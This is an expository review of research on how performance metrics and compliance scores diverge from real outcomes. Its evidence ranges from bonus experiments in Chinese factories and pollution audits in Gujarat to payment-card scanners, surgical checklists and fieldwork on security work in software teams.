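### Factory workers on a quantity bonus

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of the multitask model's central prediction in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing GPS attachments and wedging components into clocks. Managers counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the goods and did not record who had made the faulty ones. Workers who hurried therefore had little risk of being held responsible for defects.

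After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day on a bonus and about a day without one, in random order. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target, set on average 24 percent above normal output. In one clock factory, the target was 700 units an hour and each further unit earned 0.2 yuan. In another session, the bonus came to about 25 yuan for the day, on top of ordinary pay of 60 to 65 yuan. On the day without a bonus, workers received only a letter thanking them for their hard work. They did not know they were in an experiment, or that the researchers had hired inspectors to check every unit and trace each defect to a worker and an hour.

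Some of the factories paid a flat hourly wage and others already paid by the piece. Hong and colleagues report averages that differ greatly between the two groups. The defect rate here is the share of possible mistakes that a worker actually made, since a single item could contain several.

| Usual pay | Period | Units per hour | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | Baseline | 67.8 | 1.90% |
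| Flat wage | Letter only | 89.4 | 2.37% |
| Flat wage | Bonus | 117.1 | 3.16% |
| Piece rate | Baseline | 568.1 | 0.13% |
| Piece rate | Letter only | 575.5 | 0.12% |
| Piece rate | Bonus | 594.7 | 0.13% |

The fairest comparison is between the bonus and the letter, because the letter alone raised output. Among flat-wage workers, the bonus was associated with about 31 percent more output and a defect rate about a third higher. Among piece-rate workers, output rose by about 3 percent and defects hardly changed.

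Hong and colleagues estimate a much larger effect on defects, 72 percent for all workers and 97 percent for those on a flat wage. These figures come from regressions that compare each worker with himself or herself, an advantage over the raw averages. But they are differences in logarithms, and about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every record, and a change from no defects in an hour to one then counts as an enormous increase. They report that the size of the added number does not change their conclusions, but the raw averages are still a safer guide to how much quality fell. The version published in 2018 reports a statistically significant loss of quality only among flat-wage workers.

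The workers produced more under the bonus, even after subtracting defects. Whether the bonus is worthwhile depends on how much a defect costs. A factory can replace a badly packed wall clock, but one flaw in a company's login page can cost more than a month of extra features is worth.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers may have responded less because they were already working near their limit. If so, a new measure does the most damage among people who had spare capacity and were using some of it for quality. A salaried team given its first ticket target seems closer to the flat-wage workers in this respect. However, the comparison is not randomised, because each factory had chosen its form of pay to suit its main products.

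Many earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality. Hossain and List tried a quantity bonus in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could see the quality of each person's work, and quality held up. An experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*, which Hong and colleagues also discuss, paid referees to submit their reports on time. The reports arrived faster, and the advice to the editor, who knew each referee's name, was as good as before. Only the anonymous comments to the authors became slightly shorter. According to Hong and colleagues, *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) found that workers on a piece rate produced better work than those on a flat wage. People seem less likely to neglect unrewarded work when someone who matters to them can see it.

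### Auditors whom the polluters do not pay

If observation protects neglected work, it matters who observes it. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in air and waste water, and recommends improvements. The state regulator receives the report and can fine or close a factory that exceeds pollution limits.

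Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

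- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

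The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. Under both sets of rules, the researchers could then compare auditors' reports with an independent team's measurements at the same outlets.

The old system was about as bad as everyone had said. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulates (the dust in boiler smoke), with 73 percent of all plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

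Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the drop. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because the plants received them as a package. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own.

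Actual pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed plants in both groups and found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

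The improvement under accurate measurement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent.

Auditors under the old rules reported 83 percent of readings as compliant, and those under the new rules reported a share 15 percentage points lower. A regulator who judged the reform by reported compliance would have abandoned it even though pollution was falling. A company that brings in honest testers should likewise expect its security figures to get worse at first.

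The new rules mostly reduced gaming, because few people in Gujarat had believed the old figures. The experiment provides less evidence about whether effort shifts away from unmeasured work. Independent back-checks made the figures more accurate, but they covered the same pollutants at the same points in the plant as the audits did, and the accuracy bonus gave auditors no reason to improve their advice on pollution control.

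### From managers and factory workers to engineers

None of these participants was an engineer taking over a safety duty. Engineers would probably also tend to answer an easier question, since that tendency doesn't depend on anything specific to accounting. They would probably also be tempted to hurry work that nobody will trace to them. The conflict of interest is, if anything, stronger when a production team tests its own product, because the Gujarati factories at least had to hire an outside auditor. That conflict is one argument for letting outside evaluators test an AI developer's models.

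The effect sizes do not carry over to production teams. The Chinese sessions lasted about three days, while a team may keep a safety or security duty it has taken over for years. In that time it may learn to game the measure, or it may learn from an accident what the measure missed.

Back-checks would also be harder to arrange, because two competent, honest security reviewers can find different flaws in the same code, whereas two people who sample the same waste pipe should get similar readings. A company that docked a team's pay for every disagreement would partly be punishing bad luck. Once a factory could no longer choose its auditor, the auditor had little to lose by telling the truth. But a production team that reports a serious flaw may have to delay its own release, so a spot check on one reading in five might not be enough.

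In a laboratory experiment reported in *Performance pay and multitasking in mission-oriented jobs* (Jones, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2018), performance pay raised rewarded effort and reduced unrewarded effort when the job had no social mission. When the job had one, pay had little effect on either kind of effort. Engineers who care about protecting users may therefore resist a bad measure better than the clock workers did. But programmers who were given security duties in a reorganisation are less likely to care about them in this way than people who chose security as a career.

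## Statistical comparisons of compliance scores with outcomes

Experiments can show that people neglect work nobody measures, but a company also needs to know how closely its own metrics correlate with safety. Researchers have checked several common proxies, including scan passes, security tools installed, practice scores, bug counts, test coverage and completed surgical checklists, against planted flaws or real records. Evidence about closed tickets comes mostly from fieldwork, and evidence about injury rates from accident investigations.

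None of the studies below compares an organisation before and after it moved a duty from specialists to a production team, so they do not show that such a move causes a gap between scores and outcomes. The scores may have tracked outcomes just as poorly when specialists used them. The studies do give some idea of how much a team could neglect while its score stayed high.

### Scanners tested against planted flaws

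Merchants that take card payments must follow a security standard set by a council of the major card brands. Each must pass a remote scan every quarter and fill in a questionnaire about its own practices. Merchants with more than about a million transactions a year may also need an on-site audit, but for most online shops the scan is the only outside check. The retailer Target had compliant status in 2013, when it leaked the details of 40 million cards.

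Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle detect. The other six, such as storing passwords unencrypted, can't be detected from outside. They ordered scans from six commercial services as ordinary customers. For each service, they fixed only the flaws it required them to fix and repeated the scan until the shop was certified. The remaining flaws show how insecure a shop can be and still pass.

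| Service | On the council's approved list | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

Services 1 and 4 share a row because they use the same scanning system, although one charged $2,995 a year and the other $495. A vendor has to pass the council's test against a site with flaws to get on the approved list, but passing evidently did not guarantee much about the quality of its scans.

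The scanners missed some serious flaws. None detected that the shop sent login details over an unencrypted connection. They also missed that its login forms were open to SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker slip commands to the database, although they appear from the shop's traffic logs to have tested for it. The services also excused some flaws that they detected. All six found that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which means automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but four listed this as minor and issued the certificate.

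Service 2, the strictest, also reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist, because its test misread the shop's currency menu. Rahaman and colleagues rewrote the harmless code to get their certificate. A production team judged on scan passes would have to do the same, spending time without making anyone safer.

Merchants choose and pay their scanning service, much as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. A lenient service also saves work, since the shop needed 21 repairs to satisfy service 2 and only three to satisfy service 3. The study did not examine how merchants choose a service, so it is unclear whether they look for a lenient one.

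Rahaman and colleagues also ran 17 gentler checks on 1,203 working websites that took card payments. They found that 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted flaws. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but could not confirm it. Much of the 86 percent also comes from a single flaw, not checking scripts loaded from other sites for tampering, which affected 63 percent of the sites. Far fewer sent sensitive information unencrypted (14 percent) or left a database port open (5 percent).

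The researchers chose which flaws to plant, so the table doesn't show how many flaws a typical certified shop has. They also didn't compare breaches at certified and uncertified shops, so a certificate could still predict fewer breaches if the shops that fail to get one are worse. The scans date from 2019 or earlier, and vendors may have improved them since. But the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the shop, which nobody knows in a study that relies on reported breaches.

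### Security tools and hospital breaches

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) compared the number of security technologies in American hospitals with the data breaches those hospitals suffered between 2005 and 2013. Their records covered about 4,000 hospitals at the start and nearly 5,900 by the end, with 938 breaches in all. They counted up to ten technologies per hospital, such as encryption, firewalls and fingerprint readers, and weighted them equally.

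The researchers expected hospitals with more technologies to have fewer breaches but found the opposite. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with roughly 40 percent higher odds of a breach.

Angst and colleagues distinguish substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a practice into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it installs the technology to satisfy regulators and the public but changes little else. Symbolic adoption is close to checkbox compliance. No database records which hospitals did which, so the researchers assumed that the hospitals belonged to two hidden groups with different trends and estimated the groups from the data with a growth mixture model. The estimated likelihood of a breach rose steeply over the years in one group, which they labeled symbolic adopters, and stayed roughly flat after 2006 in the other, which they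 labeled substantive adopters.

The researchers sorted the hospitals by their breach trends, so they were almost certain to find that one group had a worse trend. They had to rely on the group's membership to justify calling it symbolic. Its hospitals were more often small, old, for-profit, religious and part of small health systems, as the researchers' theory had predicted. The theory also placed teaching hospitals in this group, but they tended to belong to the other one. Small, old hospitals may also lack the staff to run their security systems well. Nobody observed how any hospital used its tools, so the researchers cannot tell whether the group's worse trend reflects symbolic use of those tools or a shortage of staff.

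Angst and colleagues estimate that even among the substantive adopters, hospitals with more technologies did not see their breaches decline. They only avoided the rise found in the other group, where each extra technology added about 6 percent a year to the odds of a breach. These estimates support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that deeper integration of security into daily work leads to fewer breaches.

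According to the model, by 2013 symbolic adopters were 38 percentage points more likely to have a breach than hospitals in the other group. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals had a breach that year, so if the estimate is right, at most about one hospital in twenty was a symbolic adopter.

The breach count is itself a proxy, because a hospital with an intrusion detection system will notice break-ins that a hospital without one misses. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only one breach in ten comes to light. They also counted a breach at a health system against every hospital in it, which gave them 515 affected hospitals for 2005 to 2010, compared with 234 in an earlier study. They tested whether breaches had led hospitals to buy more technology by comparing purchases with breaches in earlier and later years, and their results hardly changed. However, hospitals with more data worth stealing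 may still attract more thieves as well as buy more protection.

Whichever explanation is right, the overall result is discouraging for a manager who measures security by the number of security tools, because hospitals with more tools did not report fewer breaches.

### Automated scores for good practice

A broader proxy scores a project on many practices. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) describes a free tool, launched in 2020 by the Open Source Security Foundation, that rates open-source software automatically. At the time, the tool scored each of 18 practices from 0 to 10 and took a weighted average, with the most critical practices counting four times as much as the least critical.

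An automatic tool can score only what it can detect. Scorecard credited a project with a security policy if it found a file named SECURITY.md. It credited a project with fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input to make it fail, if the project's name appeared on a particular list. A team told to raise its score could create the file in a minute, before it had a plan for handling reports of flaws.

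In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) compared these scores with the number of security flaws outsiders had reported in 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of reusable JavaScript and Python code. Packages with higher scores had more reported flaws, about half a flaw more for each extra point. The relationship was weak, since the total score accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in reported flaws. Models that used the individual practices did little better. The best explained 12 percent, and one predicted worse than guessing the average for every package.

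Zahan and colleagues started with scores for nearly 960,000 packages but kept only those with at least one known flaw. This left out any package whose good practices had prevented every flaw, so the result does not mean that the practices are harmful.

Suppose 10 of 100 carefully maintained packages have two known flaws each, and 50 of 100 carelessly maintained packages have one each. The first group has 20 known flaws and the second has 50. But a researcher who looks only at packages with known flaws will find two per package in the first group and one per package in the second, and so will think that care makes things worse.

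Popularity could produce the same pattern. The packages in the sample had 72 million downloads on average. Heavily used software attracts more people who look for flaws, and probably more maintainers, who raise the score. Zahan and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not control for popularity.

Zahan and colleagues still recommend four practices, including code review and active maintenance, because their models ranked these among the most useful for predicting the number of flaws. But a practice can help predict that number without reducing it. They also cite an analysis of 12,786 Java projects by the software company Sonatype, which ranked code review highly too. Sonatype was trying to distinguish projects with known flaws from the rest, so its sample presumably included projects without known flaws, which makes its analysis a better test. However, Zahan and colleagues could not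 establish whether all the Scorecard checks applied to Java projects.

The evidence therefore does not settle whether Scorecard's practices work. It gives a company little reason to treat a rise in the score from 6 to 7 as a gain in security, particularly if the rise came after somebody made it a target.

### Bug counts and test coverage

Defect counts can include entries where nothing went wrong. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects by hand. They found that 33.8 percent of the reports filed as bugs were not about bugs and had been resolved by adding a feature, updating the documentation or tidying the code. Because of these errors, on average 39 percent of the files marked as defective had never had a bug.

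Errors on this scale could easily spoil a comparison of bug counts before and after a transfer. If a specialist team files 90 bugs a quarter and a third of them are really feature requests, a production team that takes over and files correctly will report 60. The count falls by a third even though the product has not changed. A team that relabelled 30 real bugs as feature requests would produce the same fall, and only someone who read the reports could tell which team was honest.

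Five open-source projects may not represent companies that employ people to sort their reports. Misfiling adds less error to a trend than to a single count if people misfile at a steady rate. But that rate is likely to change when duties are transferred, because different people start doing the filing. Reading the reports also cannot reveal bugs that nobody reported.

Coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Managers like it because it can be measured automatically and fits on a scale from 0 to 100. It is an imperfect proxy for how well the tests catch faults, because a test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right. Researchers often measure fault detection more directly by planting small artificial errors, called mutants, and counting how many make a test fail.

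*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) examined whether test suites (the collections of tests for programs) catch more faults when they cover more code. Earlier studies had disagreed. Many of them used small programs, and some ignored the number of tests in each suite. A suite with more tests usually covers more code and also catches more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage itself does not improve fault detection.

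It Will Never Work in Theory's digest *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021) quotes the paper's conclusions that coverage had a moderate to high correlation with effectiveness when the researchers ignored suite size, but typically a low to moderate one among suites of the same size. The number of tests had a moderate to very high correlation with effectiveness. If two suites each have 200 tests and one covers 80 percent of the code while the other covers 60 percent, the first is probably only somewhat more effective, and it may not be more effective at all.

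Whether to hold test suite size constant depends on how a team responds to a coverage target. Some teams will reach 80 percent coverage by writing many more tests, which will probably catch more faults. A comparison at constant size leaves out that benefit. Other teams will stretch a few tests to run as many lines as possible, and the weaker correlation at constant size is the relevant one for them. A coverage target could therefore help the first kind of team but mislead the managers of the second, although both report 80 percent.

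*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, was more favourable to coverage. It notes that programmers seldom compare several test suites for one program, because they have only one and want to know whether it is good. Across a large set of open-source projects, the simplest measure, the share of statements that the tests run, predicted the detection of planted errors better than more elaborate kinds of coverage did. These projects were not necessarily under pressure to raise their coverage, so the result does not show that a programmer can safely aim for a high number.

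Planted errors are also a stand-in for programmers' mistakes. Holmes worked on this problem again with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), who proposed a way to assess how well a set of test goals represents a given fault. A company that records the faults its customers find can do a rougher version of this check by counting how many were in code that its tests had covered.

### Surgical checklists in Ontario

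Medicine provides a much larger comparison, with deaths as the outcome. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items for the operating team to go through. A 2009 study reported that after hospitals introduced it, in-hospital deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11 to 7 percent. Hospitals around the world adopted it quickly. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly the share of operations in which the team had used a checklist.

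Reported compliance across the province was 92 percent in the spring of 2010 and never fell below 98 percent afterwards. The hospitals supplied these figures themselves. Typically a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, determined whether the team had completed the list.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before the checklist with three months after it in 101 hospitals. Each period included more than 100,000 operations, and the analysis adjusted for the patients' age and health and for the type of surgery. The risk of death in hospital or within 30 days was 0.71 percent before and 0.65 percent after, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate went from 3.86 to 3.82 percent.

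These results rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the 2009 study, but not a modest benefit. The statistical range is from about a one-fifth reduction in the odds of death to a very slight increase. If the observed drop was real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations in the second period, which most people would consider ample reason to use a checklist.

Critics replied that hospitals had probably not used the checklist as fully as they claimed. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports remarks from an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard that was published alongside the study. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Robblee, Weiser and colleagues, 2014) is a later exchange of letters in the journal that published the study, and its opening letter took up Leape's emphasis on diligence. Some of the letter writers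 had also written the 2009 study, so they had a stake in the dispute.

Urbach and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility of poor adherence. They cite a Dutch hospital where, after the checklist became mandatory, teams completed it fully in 39 percent of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77 percent lower for patients whose teams completed the whole list, but no lower for patients whose teams completed part or none of it. Taken at face value, this means that the benefit depends on doing the checks, and that a record of having "used" a checklist is weak evidence that a team did them.

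But a 77 percent reduction is too large to believe. A team rushing a dying patient into surgery is more likely to skip items, so the patients with incomplete lists were probably sicker to begin with. Urbach and colleagues make this point too. The same caution applies to *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, which associates checklist use in heart surgery with 62 percent lower mortality, and to *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 Ethiopian health facilities that links adherence to fewer deaths around the time of surgery.

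Before-and-after studies are less prone to this problem, and their results are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 25 studies. In one of them, a US study, wound infections after bowel surgery fell by about half while overall mortality barely changed.

Three explanations fit the Ontario figures. Teams may have ticked the boxes without holding the conversations the boxes were meant to record, which would be checkbox compliance. They may have used the checklist properly and gained little from it. Or there may have been less room for improvement, since Ontario's surgical death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the 2009 study reported afterwards. Urbach and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations because no independent observers watched the operations. Unannounced observers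 at a random sample of operations, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat, would have provided much of the evidence needed to do so.

Some critics also thought that three months was too soon to judge. Urbach and colleagues repeated the analysis with shorter and longer periods and got similar results. They had a record of conditions before the change and an outcome that did not depend on the hospitals' own compliance reports, which is more than most of the software studies have, but they had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on without the checklist. The policy also gave surgical teams a new duty without taking it from any specialists, so even this study provides no direct evidence about a transfer.

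### Findings that programmers fix

The best counterexample comes from Facebook, which reported that its developers fixed most of a code analyser's findings when the tool showed them during code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. Developers fixed almost none when the analyser delivered its findings in batches.

The likely reason, in line with DORA's argument for embedding, is that a programmer whose code is under review still remembers the code, while one who opens a batch of findings has to work out again what the code was for. A company whose specialists send programmers long lists that nobody acts on already has a record of security work but little security. It could therefore become safer by putting the findings into the team's daily routine.

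The fix rate is itself a proxy, though, and a team can raise it without fixing more problems. Suppose an analyser reports 100 findings and developers fix 70. Twenty of the findings come from a rule about difficult design problems, and developers fix only five of those. If the team switches that rule off, the count becomes 65 fixes out of 80 findings. The fix rate rises from 70 to 81 percent, but five real problems that developers would have fixed now go unrepaired. The fix rate also excludes any flaw that the analyser cannot detect, like the one in the invoice page.

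Facebook's comparison was also about when developers saw the findings, not who was responsible for them. It is good evidence that timing affects whether people act on a warning. To learn whether the product became safer, the company would need outside testers to attack it under both arrangements without knowing which was in force.

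## Fieldwork, interviews and surveys in software companies

Researchers from the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology in Germany followed a product team for a year, starting when outside experts tested its product. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) reports the early results, and *Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) gives a later analysis. The papers almost certainly concern the same team, since they share three authors and describe the same sequence of events.

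### Fifty-six tickets at a software vendor

The team belonged to a multinational software vendor and built a web dashboard for analysing business processes. Its 37 members worked in seven groups across Asia, Europe and North America. Those who answered a questionnaire rated themselves highly as programmers, but only one claimed to be an expert in security. The vendor hired consultants for a two-month penetration test, in which security experts attack a product to find its weaknesses. The consultants filed 56 flaws as tickets in the developers' tracking system and rated 24 critical and 14 high. A month later they ran a three-day workshop for 23 team members.

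This was a success by the ticket count. Before the workshop, the developers had fixed only 4 percent of the flaws, or about two tickets. Eight of the 12 people who answered a second questionnaire just before the workshop had not yet looked at the test results. The developers fixed about 77 percent of the flaws in the two months after the workshop and spent more than four months on the rest. Türpe and colleagues could not tell whether the workshop or the release schedule prompted the repairs.

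The team's daily work hardly changed after the workshop. The researchers read its tickets, internal wiki and meeting minutes, and six to ten months after the workshop they interviewed 14 team members and the consultant. Developers said they were more aware of security but could not point to any specific change in how they worked. One of the seven groups had added a few general reminders to its checklist, such as one to consider whether a new feature might introduce vulnerabilities. The minutes covered how to coordinate the repairs, but the researchers found no discussion of applying the lessons to other parts of the product. When asked who was responsible for security, one developer answered, "All of us [are responsible], or not?" According to Poller and colleagues, the team dealt with the flaws in a "stabilization routine" and went on developing features as before.

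A penetration test finds only a sample of a product's flaws, as Türpe and colleagues point out, so closing every ticket does not make the product secure. If the dashboard had 200 flaws, repairing the 56 that the test found would leave 144 in place, yet the completion rate would be 100 percent. The consultants sorted the 56 flaws into 22 categories, so some kinds of mistake must have occurred more than once. Searching the rest of the code for one of those mistakes might have removed more flaws than working through the tickets, but it would not have closed any more tickets.

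Managers wanted to get the "number down" so that they could "argue internally". Developers were more worried that a repair affecting many components would break the next release. They got no extra time for security work, and one said that "if we did not do it, nobody would notice". Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern. Türpe and Poller (2017) trace part of the problem to Scrum, the method the team used to organise its work. Scrum is good at meeting explicit requirements and maximising business value, but security is often an implicit requirement that a team cannot meet by fixing bugs alone.

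However, this is not a clear case of metric displacement. The team had little security routine before the test, so the ticket count had little to replace. Managers regarded security as a general quality that self-organising teams should look after once they had some training, and gave nobody the job of arguing for it. That omission may explain the lack of change just as well as the ticket count does. The count may also have helped, since most of the flaws had gone unrepaired until the team made a concerted effort to close the tickets.

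The developers do not seem to have been surrogating either. They acknowledged that their routines needed to change but, to the researchers' surprise, defended the organisational structure that prevented it. What the managers believed is harder to tell, because someone who wants a lower number for an internal argument may know that the number is incomplete.

Türpe and colleagues do not report a second penetration test, which would have shown whether features built after the workshop had fewer flaws. They suggest tools that would make a product's security visible to managers. These tools would have to show more than open tickets, which the managers were already watching.

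### Flaws that developers chose to leave

*An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model* (Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues, 2020) describes a software company where people sometimes knew about a flaw and did not fix it, whereas the vendor's developers at least repaired what the consultants found. Two doctoral students in computer science worked inside the company for a total of a year and a half. They wrote code, attended meetings and read old tickets. They also attacked the company's software and watched how developers and managers reacted to what they found.

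Developers sometimes deliberately overlooked vulnerabilities, or even introduced them, because the company had trouble managing its responsibilities to the parties involved in its products. Some tended to leave certain flaws in place because this saved them support calls. *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company* (Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues, 2019), a poster from the same project, lists two other justifications. One was that attackers were unlikely to discover a bug that had been in an application for years. The other was that fixing everything would cost too much and the company should concentrate on innovation.

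Companies can make these decisions without a security metric. A company can openly choose to please its customers rather than protect them, and it would probably make the same choice without a ticket target. But support calls take up staff time immediately, while a break-in may never happen, so effort can drift towards what people notice even when no manager has set a target.

Ticket counts are also a poor way to detect such decisions. One reason for the project, according to the poster, is that companies often document security bugs badly when their own developers find them. If a developer knows about ten flaws but logs and repairs only four, the record shows that she closed every ticket and omits the six she decided not to fix. At the German researchers' site, the outside consultants wrote the tickets, so developers could not improve the count by leaving flaws unreported.

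The poster also reports that developers had no training in security and that managers often valued productivity over the ability to build secure software. Lack of skill was therefore part of the problem, but Palombo and colleagues conclude that it cannot explain the whole problem. The abstract does not establish whether security specialists at the company had done this work before the developers did.

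### Perfect compliance with a flawed standard

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) investigated which security problems would remain if a team fully and honestly did everything an auditor requires. Between October 2017 and September 2018, six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in security audited three American standards, one each for federal tax information, card payments, and the management of computer systems in the electric grid. At least three of the researchers read each standard line by line, assumed that an organisation followed it literally, and discarded any problem on which they could not all agree.

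They found 148 problems. Some requirements were so vague that two readers could reasonably do different things, and others left out a step that a secure system needs. A few could not be enforced, or would themselves expose sensitive data.

Four practitioners then assessed 49 of the problems. Two worked for New York City's cyber command, one had co-written the grid standard and one sat on the card industry's standards council. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere and rejected three. The researchers had favoured the most serious problems when choosing the 49, so the proportions may not hold for the other 99. For two of the standards, only one person did the check. But the practitioners made their living from the standards and had little reason to exaggerate the faults.

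The experts recognised two problems that would matter especially when a duty passes to another team. The first is a badly defined time period. If a rule requires a review every calendar year, a team can hold one in January 2025 and the next in December 2026, nearly two years later, and still comply. The second is an unclear division of responsibility. A production team may assume that the specialists still check who has access to a system, while the specialists assume that the production team now does it. Both can then tick every item they believe is theirs, although nobody checks access.

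These problems differ from checkbox compliance because the gaps are in the list of requirements itself, so a conscientious team would have them too. Such a team might notice what the list omits, but the penalties encourage it to focus on what is listed. Stevens and colleagues mention a $10 million fine for one energy company, and one of their partner organisations had 10 percent of its workforce working only on compliance. All four experts had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, although the US National Institute of Standards and Technology insists that nobody intended this use. Stevens and colleagues also cite evidence that many organisations do the required work just before an audit and neglect it until the next one.

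A programmer who spotted a gap would have had trouble getting it fixed, because the researchers found no clear process for reporting faults in the standards, though they did secure one change to the card-payment standard. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes organisations that add their own security measures where they think the mandatory ones fall short. People working to a compliance target can therefore still think about what it leaves out.

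### Ethics staff in companies that reward launches

Staff who work on the social effects of AI products have reported related difficulties. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). The practitioners commonly struggled with a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs against performance, and incentives that conflicted with their work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their companies prioritised product launches and rewarded progress on metrics, but the workers found ethics hard to express as a metric. Frequent reorganisations, which have also affected alignment staff at AI developers, made it harder for the workers to keep the knowledge and contacts they relied on.

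This differs somewhat from the software vendor's case, where security at least had a ticket count. Ethics specialists may do their best work without producing anything that can be counted, like a security reviewer who talks a manager out of a feature. Existing measures, such as launch dates, then take priority by default. A manager might respond by counting completed ethics reviews, which would give the work some standing but create the same problem as counting closed tickets. Both studies rely on staff self-reports, so they are better evidence of the pressures staff felt than of the products' effects on users.

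### How common the transfer is

The best available figure on how often developers take over security comes from Checkmarx, which sells security tools to developers and so has an interest in the answer. *Nearly Half of Development Teams Now "Own" Application Security* (2025) reports the company's survey of 200 chief information security officers at companies with more than $750 million in annual revenue and at least 180 developers. Among organisations that develop software-based products, 50 percent assigned responsibility for security to the security chief and 43 percent had moved oversight to development teams.

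The headline is misleading because the 43 percent is a share of organisations, not of development teams. Checkmarx asked only security chiefs, and developers may see the division of work differently. The announcement gives no comparable figure for an earlier year, so readers cannot tell from it how quickly the transfer is happening. Smaller companies may be quite different. A company that has changed its oversight may still have its specialist team. More than half of the organisations said most of their development teams were fully integrated with the security programme, which could easily involve specialists.

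In the same survey, 62 percent of security chiefs reported application-security metrics to their boards, and most of these reported only counts of vulnerabilities. ITPro's *CISOs take the back seat as dev teams claim responsibility* (2025) adds that the survey report warned of uneven protection and blind spots as responsibility moves. That warning comes from a company that sells a remedy, and the published figures do not compare companies that moved oversight with those that did not.

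### Teams that took up the purpose

Some developers have adopted the goals of security work as well as its tasks. Tuladhar and colleagues (2021) placed a doctoral student in a software company for eight months as an ordinary new engineer, and the development team began to work more securely during that time. The researchers attribute this to the engineers seeing how security knowledge applied to their own products. Developers who already had security expertise and wanted better practices worked on the code with their colleagues, who learned by applying the knowledge themselves.

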